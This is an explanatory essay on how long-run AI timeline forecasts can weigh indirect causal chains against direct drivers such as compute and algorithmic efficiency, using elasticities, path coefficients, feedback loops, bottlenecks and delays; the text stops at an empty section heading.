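# Weighing indirect causal chains against direct drivers in long-run technology forecasts

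## What is a direct driver, and what is an indirect mechanism?

A long-run technology forecast is an estimate, made years or decades ahead, of when a technology will arrive or how capable it will be. Forecasters usually start from quantities that are already measured every year, such as the price of a component or research spending. Wars, laws, education and inventions in neighbouring fields could also change the date, but only through several intermediate events. Forecasters have to decide how much weight to give these indirect causes relative to the measured trends.

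One example is the date at which AI systems will be able to do most of the work that people do remotely at a computer. Estimates for similar milestones differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the policy institute RAND found that prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. They compared these with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The same survey put the full automation of labour at 2116, a milestone that also requires employers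 to adopt the machines. The remote-work date concerns what AI will be able to do, which is a separate forecast from what it will have replaced.

Suppose a forecaster has settled on 2035 and then hears two reasons to change it. One colleague says that developers will soon slow the growth in computing power used for each new model, so the date should be later. Another says that embryo selection, in which parents using IVF choose among embryos by genetic score, will produce more capable researchers, so the date should be earlier.

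A direct driver is an input whose changes affect the forecast technology in one well-measured step. Computing power is a direct driver of AI. When its growth slows, developers train the next model with less computing power than the trend implied, and the model is weaker as a result. Years of data relate computing power to model performance.

Embryo selection would affect AI progress through a much longer chain of causes. Clinics have to be able to identify embryos with higher expected intelligence, and enough parents have to want this. The children have to grow up and go into AI research, and their ability has to speed that research up. Each cause-and-effect step is a link, and a cause that affects the technology only through two or more intermediate effects is an indirect mechanism. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a brainstormed list of developments that might precede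 advanced AI, includes genetic enhancement because it might accelerate research in general, and especially research that depends more on "genius" than on money.

Forecasters also use "direct" to describe how they measure a technology's performance, rather than how a cause reaches the technology. In 2023 the research institute Epoch AI published a model called the Direct Approach, which Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains step by step. The model estimates how much computing power it would take to train a system whose scientific writing a reader could not tell from a human's over the length of a typical paper. It then projects when developers could afford that much, and it gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033. The name distinguishes the model from methods that estimate a proxy for performance, for instance by analogy with the human brain.

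### The direct drivers of AI progress

Four direct drivers recur in quantitative forecasts of AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, about 5×10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 by Epoch AI's estimate. Hardware price-performance is the amount of computing that a dollar's worth of chips provides. Spending is what developers pay for training runs and for the chips and buildings used in them. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. The growth rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and, for algorithmic efficiency, from the estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

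| Direct driver | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Spending on training | 3.5× | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× to 10×, by estimate | Cunningham and colleagues |

The rows for compute, price-performance and spending overlap. Compute is spending multiplied by computing per dollar, and 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth. Some of that agreement is luck, since the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. A forecaster who lists cheaper chips, bigger budgets and more compute as three reasons for an early date counts the same growth twice.

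Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the four. The estimate of 3× covers only pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. For the whole training process, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5× and another of 10×. As a simpler measure, they report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. The differences matter because forecasters multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15× a year with the 3× estimate and 50× with the 10× estimate.

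To turn inputs into a date, a forecaster also needs a measure of what AI can do. Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models. Epoch AI gives a rise of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

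The other common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, which evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known series. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR tested the model in late 2025 and found a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

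Both measures show progress speeding up with the reasoning models, though Epoch AI could not estimate the new rate precisely. Neither measures remote work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, and that OpenAI's and Google's own records of everyday use show far shorter horizons. The trend lines don't determine which score, or which horizon at which success rate, would amount to "most remote work", so whoever forecasts the date has to decide.

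The step from inputs to capability is the best measured in the field, but it still leaves considerable room for error. Cunningham and colleagues infer from Epoch AI's data that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 ECI points. Effective compute growing at 15× a year should then add nearly 18 points a year. The observed gain is 14, which is a decent fit for such a rough calculation. With the high estimate of algorithmic efficiency, however, the prediction is about 25 points, which is much too high. The error could lie in the efficiency estimate, in the compute figures (which are scarce for models since 2024), or in the assumption that better algorithms and more compute raise the score in the same way.

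### "Direct" is a matter of degree

Every direct driver has causes of its own. Training compute has grown because developers use more chips, use better chips and train for longer. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier runs has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and longer runs have supplied roughly a third of all scaling since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, so this source of growth may end around 2027. If nothing replaced it, fivefold annual growth in compute would drop to between 2.9× and 3.6×, depending on whether one removes the one-third share or the 1.4×. Developers could respond, however, by buying more chips. So the colleague who predicted slower compute growth was relying on a short causal chain as well as a trend.

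The revenue of AI companies has grown by around 3× a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the laboratories' budgets depend mostly on what investors expect and much less on current revenue. A striking new model raises investors' expectations, which brings in funding for the chips used to train the next model. In this chain, compute is a direct driver, and a change of mood on the stock market is an indirect mechanism that works through compute.

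Chip supply also limits how fast an AI company can add computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5× a year, so a company can sustain faster growth only by taking a larger share, as Anthropic and OpenAI have been doing. Epoch AI argues that once they hold most of the supply, their growth will follow world production, which would be hard to speed up because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

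The hardware trend combines even more causes. Kokotajlo listed nine routes to better hardware, including specialised chips, three-dimensional circuits, wafer-scale chips and ordinary economies of scale. A forecaster can extrapolate the total without knowing what each route contributes. But progress is less steady than the smooth annual figure implies. Epoch AI found that price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

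The difference between a direct driver and an indirect mechanism, then, is mostly where good measurement begins. Sarma and colleagues defend the usual inputs on similar grounds. They argue that compute follows from the economics of hardware, that scaling laws (the fitted relations between a model's size, data and compute and its performance) have held up, and that investment reflects the informed judgment of people with money at stake. The argument about investment is the weakest, because if investors' expectations rest partly on published forecasts, their spending is not independent evidence for those forecasts.

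### Four quantities for weighing a chain

To judge how far a proposed mechanism should move a date, a forecaster needs to estimate how likely the mechanism is to operate, how large its effect will be at the end of the chain, how long that effect will take to arrive, and what share of it is already present in the trend.

The probability that a chain operates is the probability that all its links hold. Links are rarely independent, so estimating it usually requires conditional probability, the probability of an event given that certain others have happened. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superhuman AI researcher has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10 per cent chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 25 per cent chance. The overall probability is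 then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 48 per cent, so quoting the 60 per cent without its condition would overstate the forecast.

Kokotajlo's list came with a button that generated a random future from the probabilities the reader had entered. It treated every item as independent, and some of the futures it produced made no sense. His remedy was to apply conditional probability by hand, generating five years at a time and revising all the probabilities to reflect what had happened so far in that future.

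The size of an effect is usually measured as an elasticity: the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of research output to the number of researchers is 0.5, a laboratory that hires 10 per cent more researchers without buying them extra computers gets about 5 per cent more research. An elasticity describes one link in a causal chain, and the next link may shrink or enlarge the effect. The result that matters is the change in a milestone's date, which also depends on how far off the milestone is. If AI progress became 10 per cent faster from today, a milestone ten years off would arrive about eleven months sooner, and a milestone two years off only about two months sooner.

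A long delay can be enough to keep an indirect mechanism from affecting a forecast. A child whose parents selected the embryo in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2052, later than even the survey's median of 2047, so embryo selection can hardly affect a date in the 2030s, whatever it does for research. Direct drivers have shorter but still significant delays. According to Epoch AI's figures, a developer that raises money today for a gigawatt-scale data centre waits about two years for it to be built.

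Forecasters most easily overlook how much of a mechanism's effect is already in the trend. A trend fitted to past data includes the effect of everything that was acting while the data came in, so only a change in a mechanism's strength justifies an adjustment. For example, engineers at AI companies already use AI to build AI. METR spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the company's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on its own version of the ECI, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster scaling of training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A forecaster who extends Anthropic's scores from the past year has already included much of this help, and would count it twice by adding a bonus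 for AI-assisted research. Some addition is needed when extending the trend from before October 2025, because that trend leaves out most of the acceleration.

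## How does an effect change along a chain of causes?

Suppose a government permanently raises its spending on science scholarships by 10 per cent. More students take degrees, some of the extra graduates join AI companies, the companies do more research, and the research raises algorithmic efficiency. If each of these four links has an elasticity of 0.5 (an invented figure), graduates increase by 4.9 per cent, AI researchers by 2.4 per cent, research output by 1.2 per cent and algorithmic efficiency by 0.6 per cent. The final effect is very small compared with the original increase, although no single link is especially weak.

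### Multiplying along a path and adding across paths

If Y = X^*a*, a 1 per cent rise in X raises Y by about *a* per cent, so *a* is the elasticity of Y to X. If Z = Y^*b*, then Z = X^(*a*×*b*), and the elasticity of Z to X is *a* × *b*. Each further link multiplies the result by another elasticity. For the scholarships, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625, so a 10 per cent increase at the start of the chain produces an increase of about 0.6 per cent at the end. Real links are rarely exact powers, but the chain rule of calculus gives the same result for small changes, as long as the forecaster measures each elasticity at present conditions.

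A cause often affects an outcome through more than one route. If X raises both Y and W, and Z = Y^b × W^d, then the elasticities along each route multiply, and the total elasticity of Z with respect to X is the sum of the two products.

Cunningham and colleagues use both rules to analyse AI progress, and they draw the causes as a graph. Each quantity is a node, an arrow from one node to another marks an input, and the strength of the arrow is an elasticity. Their graph separates the level of algorithmic efficiency, A, from the rate at which researchers improve it, which they write as Ȧ. Two paths lead from A to Ȧ. One is direct, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The other runs through AI capabilities, C, because a more efficient algorithm produces a more capable model, and the model helps with research. The total is therefore:

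(A → Ȧ) + (A → C) × (C → Ȧ)

In an invented example, the direct arrow has a value of 0.2, and the two arrows through capabilities have values of 0.8 and 0.5. The indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the total effect is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

The geneticist Sewall Wright first suggested the method in 1918 and restated it in *The Method of Path Coefficients* (1934). He used it to relate the correlations among a set of variables to the causal relations between them. He multiplied the coefficients along each path connecting two variables, then added the products to get the correlation. His coefficients measure changes in standard deviations, whereas elasticities measure them in percentages, and his rules assume that no path leads back to its starting point.

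Wright's sum also includes paths that run backwards to a common cause and then forwards again, which contribute to a correlation but not to an effect. For example, when investors put money into an AI company, it hires researchers and buys chips, so researcher numbers and progress rise together even if the chips cause all the progress. To estimate what extra researchers would achieve, a forecaster should count only the paths that lead forwards from researchers.

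### Links that may not exist

The estimated effect of 0.6 per cent holds only if all four links are real. If each link instead has a 70 per cent chance of existing, given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has a 24 per cent chance of existing (0.7^4). The expected effect of the scholarships then falls to about 0.14 per cent, and the most likely outcome, with a probability of 76 per cent, is that they have no effect.

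Estimating each link's probability on the assumption that the earlier links hold makes a large difference. If AI companies are hiring graduates in large numbers, they probably also have the money to put them to work, so the later links may be close to certain. With 70 per cent for the first link and 95 per cent for each of the other three, the chain has a 60 per cent chance of existing. Someone who assigned 70 per cent to each link without assuming that the earlier ones held would put that chance at 24 per cent.

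An elasticity of 0.5 can mean "0.5 if the link exists" or "0.5 on average, allowing for the chance that the link has no effect". Only the first should be multiplied by the probability that the link exists. The second already includes that probability, so multiplying again would count the same doubt twice.

### How uncertainty grows

Even when forecasters are sure a link exists, they can usually estimate its strength only roughly. Suppose a forecaster estimates the strength of each link at 0.5, and the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and twice that. Statisticians describe this kind of uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Here, one standard deviation is a factor of 2.

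If the errors in the four links are independent, some of them cancel. The standard deviation of the sum of the logarithms grows with the square root of the number of links, so four links are twice as uncertain as one on the logarithmic scale. If each link is uncertain by a factor of 2, the product is therefore uncertain by a factor of 2^2, or 4. The scholarships' effect on algorithmic efficiency then has a median of 0.6 per cent and a one-standard-deviation range from about 0.15 to 2.4 per cent.

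Fully correlated errors don't cancel, so the factor becomes 2^4, or 16, which gives a range from about 0.04 to 10 per cent. Estimates are often correlated because they share an assumption. A forecaster who overrates the importance of talent will probably overrate both what extra graduates do for companies and what extra researchers do for algorithms.

The mean effect is larger than the median, because an error that quadruples a number adds more than an error that quarters it subtracts. In the independent case, the mean is about 2.6 times the median, so the mean effect of the scholarships is about 1.6 per cent if all the links exist. Multiplying by the 24 per cent chance that they do gives roughly 0.4 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent when the strengths were known exactly. Uncertainty about strength therefore partly offsets the discount for links that may not exist, and a forecaster who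 multiplies four "most likely" values will understate the expected effect.

I would be cautious about relying on that higher figure, though.

The quarter of cases in which the effect is larger than the mean contribute three-quarters of the mean, and a lognormal distribution puts no upper limit on the effect. If the real links do limit it (a 10 per cent increase in researchers can hardly yield 40 per cent more research), the true mean is lower.

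### When a chain does not weaken

Some links amplify an effect. Suppose an AI company has committed 80 per cent of its budget to existing contracts and has 20 per cent left for new projects. If its budget grows by 10 per cent and the commitments stay the same, spending on new projects rises by half, an elasticity of 5. A chain of that link followed by three links of 0.5 has an elasticity of about 0.6, ten times that of the scholarships.

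A large elasticity in the middle of a chain can also result from the choice of units. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the elasticity of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency at about 6.5, but they define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each extra point multiplies "capability" by 2.7. If they had used the exponential of a tenth of the index, the same data would give an elasticity of about 0.65, and the elasticity of the next link, from capabilities to research, would be ten times larger. The product of the two would not change, so a forecaster should judge the chain by the product of all its elasticities.

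Several weak paths can also add up to a strong effect. Sixteen separate paths, each with an elasticity of 0.0625, have a total elasticity of 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI progress feeds back into AI research through two parallel paths: AI models become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and they produce more research per unit of compute on the tasks they already do. A forecasting model that included only one path would understate the strength of this feedback loop.

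Causal paths that look separate often share a link. Scholarships, easier immigration for scientists and embryo selection could all work only by increasing the supply of capable researchers. If extra researchers contribute little, all three will have little effect. Paths can also have effects of opposite sign, so adding more of them may bring the total closer to zero.

Feedback is the most powerful exception. If a push of size 1 goes round a loop and a fraction g (the loop gain) comes back, that fraction goes round again and returns as g^2, and so on. The total effect is 1 + g + g^2 + ..., which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is below one.

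| Loop gain | Total effect after two passes | Total effect in the end |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 10 |

A feedback loop with negative gain, as when each discovery makes the next one harder, shrinks the original effect. A loop with a small positive gain adds little to it. When the gain is close to one, small differences in the gain produce very large differences in the result, and the result can exceed the estimate by more than it can fall short. For example, if the best estimate of the gain is 0.6, give or take 0.2, the multiplier is 2.5, with a range from 1.7 to 5.

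The climate paper *Missing feedbacks, asymmetric uncertainties, and the underestimation of future warming* adds one loop to the usual estimates, in which warming leads to more carbon dioxide and methane in the air. With this loop, doubling carbon dioxide is expected to cause 1.6–6.0°C of warming instead of 1.5–4.5°C. The loop adds 0.1°C at the low end and 1.5°C at the high end, largely because the other feedbacks are already strong at the high end. The paper also finds that symmetrical uncertainty about any one feedback skews the range of outcomes towards higher temperatures.

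Anyone who borrows a figure from another field should check how its terms are defined. Roe and Baker (2007) warn in *Why is climate sensitivity so unpredictable?* that much of the climate literature swaps the meanings that "gain" and "feedback factor" have in electronics. A value of 0.5 doubles the initial effect if it is the fraction fed back each round, but halves it if it is the final multiplier.

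When the loop gain is above one, each pass returns more than the one before, so the formula no longer applies. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or compute from outside. Their rough estimate is that AI is currently below that threshold. They also show that a second loop, in which AI improves the efficiency of running AI models, could bring the total above the threshold even if the main loop fell short alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find a similar condition for the wider economy. In their model, growth becomes explosive if feedback within research and feedback through higher output together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

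### Bottlenecks

Elasticities describe small changes from present conditions, and a large change can alter them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with two necessary parts, whose total computation is the sum of what each part uses. Suppose each part uses half the computation and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part twice as efficient cuts total computation to 75 per cent of its original level, so the whole algorithm becomes 1.33 times as efficient. Making the part ten times as efficient makes the whole only 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement to that part alone can make the whole more than twice as efficient. The elasticity of the whole algorithm's efficiency with respect to that part's efficiency starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 by the time the part is ten times as efficient.

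A forecaster who extrapolated from the initial elasticity of 0.5 would expect a tenfold improvement to make the whole algorithm 3.2 times as efficient. The error from this extrapolation grows with the size of the change, so it matters most for the dramatic scenarios that indirect mechanisms often involve.

The same arithmetic makes losses larger than gains. If one part makes up half the total cost, halving its cost raises efficiency by a third. Doubling its cost raises the total by half and cuts efficiency by a third, and efficiency must then rise by half to recover. A chain that removes a necessary input can therefore matter more than one that supplies more of it.

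The scarce input in AI research could be human judgment, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, or data. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about the limit, but a bottleneck would produce a curve of this shape.

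Bottlenecks can also ease. If AI learns to do the tasks that were holding research back, the elasticity may stop falling or recover. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. The dispute is then about how fast automation advances compared with how fast the remaining human tasks become the limit.

### Delay

The strength of an effect along a chain is the product of the strengths of the links, and its delay is the sum of their delays. Suppose the scholarships take five years to produce graduates, who need one year to find jobs at AI companies and another to produce research, which takes one more year to reach new models. The first effect arrives after eight years, too late to change the date of a technology that arrives in year seven.

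When the date is uncertain, the effect counts only in the futures where the technology arrives late enough. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it takes more than eight years, the expected effect falls from 0.14 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. The chain can bring forward some of the dates beyond year eight, but it cannot change the chance that the technology arrives before then, so a median of five years would stay the same.

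Delay limits feedback too, because only so many passes fit before the forecast date. A loop with a gain of 0.8 eventually multiplies a push by 5. If the forecast date is two and a half years away, a loop that takes a year per pass completes only two passes and multiplies the push by about 2.4, while a loop that takes a month per pass completes thirty and multiplies it by almost 5.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time taken by one pass through a feedback loop the generation time and argues that models of AI feedback have neglected it. Many models treat feedback as continuous, and if the feedback is strong enough, their equations have AI capability reaching infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that if each pass takes a fixed time, capability can still grow faster than exponentially but cannot become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of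 passes can happen before then and each adds a finite improvement.

Growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many passes to fit. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could approach zero, since training a model or manufacturing a new chip takes some minimum time. For a forecast with a fixed date, it is useful to estimate how many passes can happen by then.

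### Researchers and compute compared

To apply the rules to AI, suppose a milestone requires a fixed level of effective compute and is five years away on current trends. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and training compute grows 4.5-fold, the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year, or about 0.7 per cent a day.

Some indirect mechanism now makes AI companies' research staff 10 per cent more effective. Labour accounts for about a third of the cost of developing a model, and under assumptions that the next section examines, its share of cost is also its elasticity. Total research effort therefore rises by 3.2 per cent. The return to research says how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each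 year. Algorithmic efficiency ends up 3.2 per cent above its trend, and effective compute does too. At 0.7 per cent a day, that brings the milestone forward by about 4.5 days:

365 × (1/3 × 1 × ln 1.1) / (ln 3 + ln 4.5) ≈ 4.5

Even this small gain takes time to appear, with half of it arriving in about seven and a half months in the simplest equation consistent with a return of 1. Feedback could also enlarge the gain, to 9 days if the loop gain were 0.5.

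Now suppose that the growth rate of compute halves. In logarithms, half of 4.5-fold growth is 2.1-fold growth, so that compute takes twice as long to rise by any given factor. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling, the five-year wait becomes about 7 years:

5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5) / (ln 3 + ½ ln 4.5) ≈ 7.0

If halving compute growth also halves the rate of algorithmic progress, the wait becomes 10 years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that result in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using a model in which compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic research. When they add researchers as an input, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent, and the wait would be about 9 years.

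So one change moves the result by days and the other by years. But this comparison understates the researchers' effect, because it sets a single 10 per cent step against a slowdown that continues every year. The table separates the two differences under the same assumptions, leaving out the months that research takes to adjust.

| Change | Effect on a five-year wait |
|---|---|
| Researchers 10% more effective, once | 4.5 days shorter |
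| The same, if labour is the only input to research | 13 days shorter |
| Training compute 10% higher, once | 13 days shorter |
| An extra 10% in researchers' effectiveness every year | 22 days shorter |
| Growth in effective researchers rises from 3× to 9× a year | 7 months shorter |
| The same, if labour is the only input to research | 18 months shorter |
| Effective researchers stop increasing | 10 months longer |
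| Compute growth halves, algorithms unaffected | 2 years longer |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow in proportion | 5 years longer |

A single 10 per cent step in compute has only three times the effect of the same step in researchers, not counting the effect of extra compute on experiments. If labour alone limits research, the two effects are equal. The labour share is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.67 for OpenAI, which would raise the 4.5 days to 9, but no labour share would make a single 10 per cent step amount to years.

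A lasting change in the growth rate of an indirect cause can move a forecast nearly as much as a change in a direct driver, because it compounds. If labour is the only input to research and the growth of effective researchers triples from 3× to 9× a year, the milestone moves by a year and a half, compared with two years from halving compute growth. Hiring could not sustain that pace, since growth of 9× a year means about 59,000 times as many effective researchers after five years. Automated researchers might, so the chain from AI back to AI research deserves separate treatment. Even the present trend of 3× a year implies a 243-fold increase over five years, so a forecaster who extends it is already assuming that most of the growth will come from something other than hiring.

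## How can the strength of a link be estimated?

The estimate that a 10 per cent improvement in research staff would bring a milestone forward by 4.5 days depended on an elasticity of about a third between researchers and research effort, and a return to research of about 1. Nobody has measured either number directly. Cunningham and colleagues infer the elasticity from what companies spend, and the return from how fast research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown. Most links in an indirect mechanism have no such data, so forecasters have to rely on people's judgement.

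### Inferring an elasticity from costs

Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $2 billion on computing for research. If an extra dollar produced more research when spent on researchers than on computing, the company could get more research for the same money by hiring more people and renting fewer chips. Once no such switch would help, the last dollar spent on each input produces the same amount of research. One per cent more researchers costs $10 million and 1 per cent more computing costs $20 million, so the extra computing adds twice as much research. If 1 per cent more of both adds 1 per cent to research, the elasticities must be 1/3 for researchers and 2/3 for computing, the same as their shares of cost.

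In symbols, let R be research effort, X_i the quantity of input i, and p_i its price. When a company produces a given R as cheaply as possible, the price of each input is proportional to the research that one more unit would add:

p_i = μ × ∂R/∂X_i

The factor μ is the same for every input. Multiplying both sides by X_i turns the left side into spending on that input, and dividing by total spending removes μ:

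p_i X_i / Σ p_j X_j = (∂R/∂X_i) X_i / Σ (∂R/∂X_j) X_j

If doubling every input doubles R, then by Euler's theorem the last sum equals R, and the right side is the elasticity of R with respect to X_i. This condition doesn't restrict the model, because R is an unobserved index that Cunningham and colleagues define to meet it. If research as a whole gives more or less than proportional results, they account for that in the next link, from effort to algorithms.

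The assumption that companies minimise cost is more doubtful. Managers can only guess what another researcher would contribute, so cost shares reflect what managers believe about each input. Companies also can't always buy what they want. Suppose another dollar of computing would produce twice as much research as another dollar of pay, but the company can't get more chips because they are scarce. The elasticities are then 1/5 for researchers and 4/5 for computing, so the cost shares of 1/3 and 2/3 overstate researchers' importance.

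Cost shares also describe only the effects of small changes. If a company doubled its staff and left its computing fixed, the result would depend on how easily people can replace chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and computing, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and twice both. If a manager expected 25 per cent more progress from twice the researchers, the average elasticity over that range would be 0.32.

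### Inferring the return to research from growth rates

Cunningham and colleagues infer the return to research by comparing the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Efficiency has grown at a fairly steady rate while effort has increased. If ideas become harder to find, constant effort produces slower and slower growth, so steady growth implies that the extra effort is just enough to offset the extra difficulty.

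Let g_A be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A, and g_R the growth rate of effort R. Let λ be the elasticity of new improvements (Ȧ) to effort, and φ their elasticity to the level already reached. Since g_A = Ȧ/A, its own rate of growth is:

λ × g_R − (1 − φ) × g_A

The first term is the push from extra effort, and the second is the drag as A rises. With steady growth the two cancel, which gives:

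g_A / g_R = λ / (1 − φ)

The right side is the return to research. If efficiency and effort both triple each year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

The estimate also requires a measure of effort, which combines several inputs. Effort's growth rate is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of cost, so an error in the cost shares makes the estimate of effort growth wrong too. For example, if researchers account for a third of the cost and their number doubles each year, while computing accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold, effort grows about 2.8-fold. A company could instead subtract price growth from the growth of its total research spending, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no suitable price index, because computing keeps getting cheaper while wages do not.

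The estimate of algorithmic progress matters more. For each estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the table shows the return implied if effort triples each year.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5× | Pretraining, frontier models | 0.83 |
| 3× | Pretraining | 1.0 |
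| 3.5× | All of training | 1.1 |
| 10× | All of training | 2.1 |

The gap between small and frontier models suggests that estimates of algorithmic progress may include gains that depend on growing compute. Researchers usually estimate this progress as the improvement left over after accounting for training compute. If a new algorithm helps only in very large training runs, some of the apparent return to research depends on compute continuing to grow. A forecaster who assumed a return of 1 after compute stopped growing would then overestimate progress. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large runs because they expected large runs. If compute became scarce, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small ones.

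The growth ratio also fails when growth is not steady. If effort suddenly began growing 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold, efficiency would at first keep tripling, so the ratio would be 0.5 even if the true return were still 1. Effort may already be accelerating like this. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

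Even an exact estimate of the ratio doesn't determine how quickly research raises efficiency. A return of 1 could mean λ = 1 and φ = 0, or λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5. If efficiency normally triples each year, half of the eventual gain from a one-off rise in effort arrives in about seven and a half months in the first case and fifteen months in the second, a difference that matters for a milestone two years away.

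### What a randomised trial can measure

A randomised trial measures a link more directly. Researchers assign an input at random, so the groups differ only in that input and by chance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced software developers less productive. They also cite later surveys, in which technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times and Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high.

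The elasticity needed for the chain is the gain from making AI slightly more capable. Most studies of this kind instead compare work with AI and work without it, so even an accurate figure from them would not be that elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues would therefore like to see a randomised trial that measures the benefit of extra capability. Such a trial would still measure people's productivity, and people's work is only part of research effort.

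Suppose a trial gave half of a company's engineers one model and the other half a model that scored 10 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the second group worked twice as fast. If research effort has an elasticity of 1/3 with respect to labour, doubling labour's effectiveness multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), a gain of 26 per cent, or about 2.3 per cent per point, compounded. A forecaster who took "twice as fast" to mean twice as much research would overstate the total gain almost fourfold.

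The conversion assumes that the tasks in the trial represent all of the engineers' work. A trial of coding tasks would miss delays that arise when colleagues have to review much more code or when everyone has to wait for the same chips.

Trials also need to be large to detect small improvements. If the time that similar tasks take typically varies by a factor of 2, a trial needs about 16 tasks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of speed. It needs about 3,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 5 per cent gain. Comparing models that are far apart is therefore easier, although the average effect over a wide gap may hide a recent increase.

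Nobody can run a randomised experiment on wars or changes in immigration law. Economists sometimes find events that come close to one, such as the wartime case in the next section. For many links, though, forecasters have only expert judgement.

### Cross-impact analysis

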